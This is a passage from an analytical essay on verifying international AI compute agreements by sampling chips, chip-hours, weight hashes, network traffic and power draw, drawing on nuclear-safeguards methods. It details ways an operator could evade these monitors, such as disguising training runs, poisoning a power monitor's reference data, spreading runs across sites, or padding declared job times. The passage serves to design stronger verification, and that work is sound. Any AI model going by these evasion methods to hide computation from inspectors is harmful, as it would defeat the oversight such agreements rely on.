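| Innocent errors | Missing chips | Chance of an alarm: 230 checks, accept 0 | Chance of an alarm: 1,250 checks, accept 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 90% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99% | 91% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 94% | 18% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 90% | 5% |

An operator who keeps unusually good records can hide missing chips within the plan's tolerance for errors. If there are no innocent errors, 1,000 missing chips produce exactly as many wrong records as the plan allows, and the chance of detection falls to 5%.

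It would be safer to apply the acceptance number only to errors that inspectors can trace. If a serial number is wrong because a technician replaced a chip, the operator should be able to produce the repair record and account for the old chip. Inspectors could count such errors towards the 18 but still raise an alarm over a single chip that nobody can find. If the operator could explain 95% of the innocent errors, 50 records in the fleet would remain unexplained. The chance of a false alarm would then be about 11% with a sample of 230 and about 47% with a sample of 1,250. Inspectors would therefore do better to use the smaller sample to look for missing chips and investigate each discrepancy thoroughly.

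### Chips on the move

Data centers buy, sell and repair chips, so the list can change between the declaration and the inspection. An operator who can't produce a selected chip might claim to have shipped it the day before. Baker suggests requiring data centers to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives, much as fuel plants hold items under mailbox declarations. Attestation also makes it harder to borrow chips from another site for an inspection, because it would reveal a borrowed chip's identity.

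Chips in transit need their own stratum. If 2,000 of the 100,000 chips are in transit, a diverter could hide the goal quantity among them by describing 1,000 stolen chips as late deliveries. Five random checks at the destination would give at least a 90% chance of exposing this, provided each shipment has a deadline.

An operator could also divert chips by writing them off as broken, then repairing them elsewhere, or by pretending that working chips had failed. At 450 replacements a year, it could write off 1,000 chips in a little over two years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction. Baker instead suggests keeping old chips in monitored storage until they are unusable or obsolete.

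Avellar and Grunewald also propose a way to check chips without visiting the data center. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and require the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald expect this to add only a small fraction to the number of chips removed in normal replacements. Assuming one round a year, that would be true for a goal quantity of 10,000 chips, which requires 24 requests. A goal quantity of 1,000 chips requires 230 requests, which would add about 50% to the 450 normal replacements.

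The deadline matters more than the number of requests. If 1,000 chips are missing, a random sample of 230 includes only two or three of them on average. A smuggler who could retrieve those few before the deadline would pass the test without recovering the rest. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use established couriers, which would make it harder to send a chip from an unauthorised location.

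### Chips that are on nobody's list

Inspectors can't find an undeclared data center by sampling from an operator's declaration, so they need a second source of information, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that the company's Malaysian data centers contain tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. This is an allegation about one company, but comparing chips imported with chips present is the equivalent of a material balance in nuclear accounting. As in a store of intact items, the difference should be zero once inspectors have allowed for resales, transfers and scrap.

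Inspectors can also sample from the makers' sales records instead of the operators' declarations. They would choose chips at random from everything shipped and trace each one through distributors and resellers to its present location. A diverter couldn't avoid selection by leaving a chip out of a declaration. If 5% of the shipped chips had been diverted, successfully tracing 45 would give inspectors a 90% chance of finding at least one diverted chip.

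Inspectors could also use such a sample to estimate the scale of smuggling. Tavenner mentions an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but such figures are very uncertain because they are based on cases that investigators or journalists have found. If inspectors traced 1,000 random chips and found that 50 had been diverted, they could estimate the diverted share at 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

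Traces are hard to complete. Avellar and Grunewald describe a supply chain that can run from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor and one of many small resellers. Following it abroad may require access to foreign companies' records, and smugglers can forge documents. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as having low effectiveness, useful mainly against less sophisticated smugglers. A trace is much stronger if it ends with an inspector testing the chip. Inspectors also need to count chips they can't trace as unresolved, because leaving them out of the results would probably exclude many of the diverted chips.

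Sales records don't cover chips that a state has made in secret. Baker proposes monitoring chip factories and their suppliers, watching for undeclared construction by satellite, and allowing inspections of suspicious sites. He tentatively judges the combined system highly reliable, partly because similar methods have worked in nuclear arms control. But only some parts of this system have a sampling formula, and Baker and colleagues separate the search for hidden data centers from checks on declared ones. For that search, they rely partly on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, whose effectiveness they describe as unclear.

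Even if inspectors found all 230 chips in place, they would not know who was using them or what they were computing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location means little without context, since a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

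## Sampling periods of data-center activity for undeclared training

Inspectors can't tell what chips have been computing by counting them, so an operator could keep an accurate inventory and still use part of it for a training run that an agreement forbids. To look for such a run, inspectors have to sample computing time instead of objects. The unit might be one hour of activity on a single chip or on a whole cluster (a group of chips networked to work together). A defect is a unit in which the hardware did something other than the declared work.

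Inspectors can catch an undeclared training run only while it is under way or while some record of it survives. Once the run ends, the operator can move the finished model elsewhere and overwrite the chips' memory. An emptied drum at a nuclear plant, by contrast, stays empty until someone refills it, so inspectors can still find it later. Fuel plants do have a milder version of the timing problem, since inspectors can check a mailbox declaration only while the container it describes is still on site.

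### 279 chip-hours

Let f be the share of all units that the undeclared run occupies, and q the chance that a check recognises one of those units. A random check exposes the run with probability fq and misses it with probability 1 − fq. If the checks are independent, the chance that all n of them miss is (1 − fq)ⁿ. Setting this at or below β and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − fq)

With q = 1, this is the equation from the inspection game, with f in place of the goal quantity's share of the stock.

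Suppose that an operator has a cluster of 10,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for 30 days. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the training of PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, at about this amount of computing, if the chips are Nvidia H100s running at full speed. The run takes 720,000 of the 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, so f is 0.1 × 30/365, or 0.82%. For a 90% chance of detection:

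| Unit checked | Share occupied by the run (f) | Chance of recognising it (q) | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip for one hour | 0.82% | 100% | 279 |
| One chip for one hour | 0.82% | 50% | 560 |
| The whole cluster for one hour | 8.2% | 100% | 27 |
| The whole cluster for one hour | 8.2% | 50% | 55 |

The earlier rule of thumb gives nearly the same answer. A year of computing has room for about 122 runs of this size, and 2.3 checks per run gives about 280 checks.

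Checking the whole cluster each time takes a tenth as many checks, because the training run is always somewhere in the cluster during its 30 days. But each check covers 10,000 chips, and the inspector has to recognise training that uses only a tenth of them. If the inspector recognised it only one time in ten, the number of checks would rise back to 279.

The chance that the 27-check plan catches a run also depends on how long the run lasts. An operator could do the same amount of training in three days by using every chip. The run would still occupy 0.82% of chip-hours, so 279 single-chip checks would have a 90% chance of catching it, but the 27 whole-cluster checks would have only a 20% chance. An inspector who wants protection against short runs needs either the larger sample or other evidence that the cluster did not drop its declared work for three days.

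### Consecutive hours, advance notice and scattered runs

If an inspector arrived at a random time and watched the cluster for 27 hours in a row, which might be convenient, the chance of catching the 30-day run would be about 8.5% instead of 90%. Observations in neighbouring hours nearly always have the same result, so the 26 hours after the first barely increase that chance.

Spreading the checks out works better. The inspector can divide the year into 27 equal periods of about 13.5 days and check one random hour in each. A continuous 30-day run always covers at least one whole period, so the checks are certain to catch it if q is 1. If the operator breaks the run into pieces, the chance of detection is still at least 90%, no matter when the pieces run. But the operator must not learn when each check happens, or it could wait for the check in one period and then train undetected until the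 next period begins.

Even purely random checks fail if the operator has warning of them. An operator who sees an inspector at the gate can save the model, load the declared work and resume training after the inspector leaves. On average, only about two of the 27 checks would fall within the 30-day run, so the operator would lose a few of the run's 720 hours by evading them.

As with replica chips, the checks can also share a weakness. A disguise that makes training look like permitted work will probably stay effective all year. If there is a 50% chance that it fools the inspector's method every time, then even far more than 560 checks can't raise the chance of detection above 50%.

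Finally, the operator can spread the run over several sites. If it uses 100 chips in each of ten clusters of 10,000, the run occupies only 0.08% of each cluster's chip-hours. Checking 279 chip-hours in one cluster then gives a 21% chance of detection, and inspectors need about 2,800 checks across all ten clusters to restore the 90% chance. The formula still applies if f is the run's share of all the chip-hours the operator could use for it.

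Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could make such spreading impractical by limiting the rate at which data flows in and out of each group of, for example, 128 chips. The connection would be fast enough to carry text to and from users but too slow for the updates that chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code, although inspectors would need physical access to install and monitor the limits.

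### Sampling the past

If every chip's activity leaves a record, inspectors can draw their sample after the period ends, when the operator can no longer react. The operator commits to the records as they are made, for example by sending the inspectorate a cryptographic hash of each hour's entry. The inspectorate later picks random chip-hours, and the operator must produce the entries that match those hashes.

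Inspectors then don't have to arrive during the run. If the operator keeps its records for 90 days, a visit every 90 days lets inspectors reach every entry before it expires. Without records, a single random visit has only an 8.2% chance of falling within the 30-day run.

The log needs an entry for every chip in every hour, including the hours when a chip was idle or broken. The hidden run in the example needs only 0.82% of the chip-hours, so an operator who could leave 1% of entries blank and blame faulty equipment could hide the whole run in those blanks. Inspectors therefore have to treat a missing entry as a failed check unless other evidence explains it.

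An operator can commit to a false log as easily as a true one, so inspectors need to compare the log with evidence that is harder to falsify. The main candidates are saved copies of the model, traffic between chips, electrical measurements and the results of rerunning the declared work.

### Saved copies of the model

Shavit designed a scheme in 2023 that would let inspectors sample chips instead of periods of time. At random moments, about once every ten days on average, software built into each chip would pause the chip's work and record a hash of the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) held in the chip's memory. A model too large for one chip is split among many, so each hash covers one chip's share. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew it could load false weights just before the recording.

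The chip itself now holds a record of the past month. A chip that spends 30 days on a training run has a 95% chance of saving at least one hash from it. In the 10,000-chip cluster, f is now the share of chips in the run, 10%, and q is at most 95%. Inspectors need to examine 24 randomly chosen chips for a 90% chance of finding such a hash. They could do this once at the end of the year, or every month to catch the run sooner.

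A hash from early in a run doesn't show a violation, because the operator might have stopped before reaching the permitted limit. Shavit therefore promises the stated chance of detection only for runs that reach at least twice the limit. Inspectors can compensate by planning for a limit half as large.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine each year to have a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end:

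| Size of training run | Operations | Checks a year among 100,000 chips | Checks a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected 280-billion-parameter model | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected trillion-parameter model | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

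The figures assume chips with the speed of an H100. Some are a little too high, apparently because they come from an approximation that is accurate only when the training run uses a small share of the chips. For the trillion-parameter model and 100,000 chips, Shavit's own formula gives about 45 checks a year instead of 60.

As in a nuclear store, inspectors need more checks when the stock is larger and fewer when the goal quantity is larger. Faster chips also increase the number of checks, because a training run of a given size then needs fewer chips. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks a year each, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

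Shavit also considers whether the operator could avoid detection by trading the number of chips against the length of the run. If the operator uses fewer chips for longer, each chip is less likely to be in a monthly sample, but there are more monthly samples. The two effects nearly cancel, and the chance of detection falls by less than 5% even if the run takes 100 times as long. If the operator uses more chips for less time, the same total number of saved hashes is spread across more chips, which only helps the inspector.

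Once inspectors find a hash, the operator has to produce a full record of the training that led to the hashed weights, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors choose a few stretches between saved copies, repeat the training in each and check whether they get nearly the same weights. The match can't be exact because small variations in the hardware make even two honest runs produce slightly different weights.

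Shavit leaves the reliability of this comparison as an open problem. Researchers had already found ways to forge records that passed an earlier version of the test. An operator who had done the training would be harder to catch than those forgers, because it would know the true record and might be willing to use more computing on a forgery than on the run. The 95% is therefore only the chance that a chip from the run holds a hash. To get q, inspectors would have to multiply it by the chance that they recognise a false record.

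One precaution is to make the operator commit to the data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will save. This suits training on a fixed set of data, but it is unclear how it would work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates new data during training.

The scheme also needs chips that save the hashes reliably. Shavit notes that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Operators also use the same chips for other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit would exempt some of these chips, which removes them from the sample, until inspectors can distinguish such work from training.

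### Traffic between chips

Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data after every step. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring the connections between chips with network taps that both sides have vetted. The taps would copy the traffic, and inspectors would compare it with the traffic the declared work should have produced. The taps could be added to existing chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

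The taps have to be inside the data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, points out that the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the internal network. Traffic that crosses the boundary, such as downloaded data and saved models, is modest and irregular. An operator can remove even this traffic by disconnecting the training network from the outside.

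*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a boundary tap that would record hashes of everything entering or leaving a data center. The tap is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, but it doesn't directly prevent the work itself. Its designers suggest adding internal network taps, which could capture the numbers used in the computation.

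Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of using the traffic inside a cluster to show that the cluster ran the declared work and nothing else. To plan a sample of tapped hours, inspectors would need a value of q for this check, measured against an operator trying to imitate declared traffic.

### The current drawn by one chip

An advantage of electrical measurements is that inspectors can use their own instrument and keep it separate from the operator's software. The size of the load alone is a poor clue. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, which is also normal for other large electricity users, so inspectors have to look at how the load changes from moment to moment.

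Scher and Thiergart suggested recording what permitted work looks like on the operator's own chips and raising an alarm whenever later readings differ. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea on one Nvidia H200 chip. A probe clamped around a supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, answered prompts, trained a small language model or ran other programs. In some recordings, Kimpson disguised the training, for example by alternating it with permitted work or changing the timing of its steps.

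The software learned only from recordings of permitted work. In every group of disguises, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. When it monitored the current continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. Kimpson contrasts this with two earlier systems that learned from examples of training. They recognised ordinary training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but their detection rates fell to between 43% and 88% for some disguises missing from those examples.

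False alarms could still be a problem, because the monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, inspectors who sampled 279 chip-hours of permitted work would have about 32 false alarms to investigate, and monitoring all 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. The true rate could be much lower or higher, because the test included less than half an hour of permitted text generation and the chip was idle for the rest. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, not that it was training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran other programs that Kimpson had left out of the declaration.

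The larger danger is that the monitor fails to raise an alarm during hidden training. Inspectors set its alarm threshold using recordings they believe show only permitted work. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds in all, to the 340 windows used to set the threshold. The monitor then missed every window of one kind of hidden training, and it raised no extra alarms on permitted work that could have alerted inspectors to the problem. In the sampling formula, q fell from 100% to zero for that disguise, so checking more hours would not have helped.

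Inspectors can test the monitor by deliberately running some training, but they have to use the best disguise they can think of. The spoiled monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so it would have passed a test that used only that. Kimpson recommends that inspectors also witness the original recordings and spread them over several days, because a monitor using a short reference from one session flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

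The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as GPT-3. The simulated operator did not adjust its disguises to evade the monitor. Kimpson also did not test the disguise that had worked best against the earlier systems, in which the operator trains only a small add-on to a model and mixes this training with other work.

### A meter for the whole building

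A meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for training in simulated readings from such a meter. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second. This produces a regular pulse in the building's power use. The researchers' method tracks the pulse even when its rate drifts.

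The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute window. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated it. The strongest version hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model.

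The extra computing also helps the inspector, because an operator who needs twice as much has to run for twice as long or use twice as many chips, which doubles f and roughly halves the number of checks needed.

These results don't carry over to the run on a tenth of the cluster, because the hidden run in the simulation accounted for 90% of the AI work's peak power. The honest data centers in the comparison also had some small training runs in the background, and a run on a tenth of the chips would look more like those. Other loads with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm, and nobody had yet tried the method on readings from a real data center with many chips.

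### Adding up the energy

Inspectors could also use a power meter to estimate the total amount of computing, regardless of its type. Scher and Thiergart call the general approach compute accounting. It resembles a nuclear material balance, but tracks computing instead of plutonium. The operator declares how it used its chips, inspectors verify as much of this as they can, and the operator tries to show that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run.

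But the energy needed for one operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. Operations in the same 16-bit number format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each, depending mainly on the numbers involved. An operator can run its declared work on numbers that need little energy, let the inspectors assume that it used numbers that need more, and use the difference to power hidden work.

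In a demonstration, an honest schedule and a cheating one used the same total energy, although the cheating one did hidden work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. Kimpson and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on what an operator could hide. It falls as inspectors learn more or can rule out more:

| What the inspectors know or assume | Most computing that could be hidden, as a share of declared capacity |
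|---|---|
| Energy used, and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 34% |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as two measured language-model calculations | 7.1% |
| Also that the chip's background power is that of a chip in use | 5.9% |

The first figure exceeds 100% because hidden work could use a faster 8-bit format. The other figures hold only if inspectors know the chip's clock speed, which no available method can establish reliably. Without knowing the clock speed, rerunning the declared work would lower the limit only to about 100%. The 34% figure also depends on an assumption about how closely the inspectors' chips match the operator's.

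Whether 5.9% is good enough depends on the length of the accounting period. At full speed, the run on 1,000 chips uses 10% of the cluster's capacity for a month. If the single-chip limit held for a whole cluster, a monthly account would reveal the run. In a yearly account, the run would be only 0.8% of capacity and would fall within the uncertainty, just as a small loss of plutonium does in a large plant's yearly balance. At half speed, it would use 5% of a month's capacity and could escape the monthly account too. Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that the limit holds for a cluster, where the operator can also choose how to divide the work among chips.

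### Running declared work again

Inspectors can check a declared piece of work by repeating it from a saved starting point and comparing the results. A match shows that the declared work is real, so the chips were not available for other work, but it doesn't reveal hidden training directly.

An operator could try to hide the 30-day run by inventing work to fill its 720,000 chip-hours. A random sample of declared chip-hours would be as likely as before to include an invented one, so inspectors would again need 279 single-chip checks or 27 whole-cluster checks. Repeating 27 hours of the whole cluster's work would take about 0.3% of a year's computing. Shavit suggests that operators would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

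The repetition has to run on chips that both sides trust, because the operator won't want to reveal its models and the inspectors won't want to rely on the operator's machines. A trusted cluster is likely to be small. One with 100 chips would need 2,700 hours, nearly four months, to repeat those 27 hours, even if the work could be divided to fit. Baker and colleagues also list the unsolved problem of recognising programs and data that an operator has designed to pass a partial repetition.

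An operator could declare only real work but slightly overstate how long each job took. Overstating every running time by about 0.8% would free enough chip-hours for the whole undeclared run. Inspectors who repeated the jobs would get the right results, so they would have to find the discrepancy in the timing. This is the computing equivalent of a bias defect, and to detect it inspectors would need to know each job's expected speed on the operator's cluster to better than 1%. Baker and colleagues list estimating that speed as an unsolved research problem.
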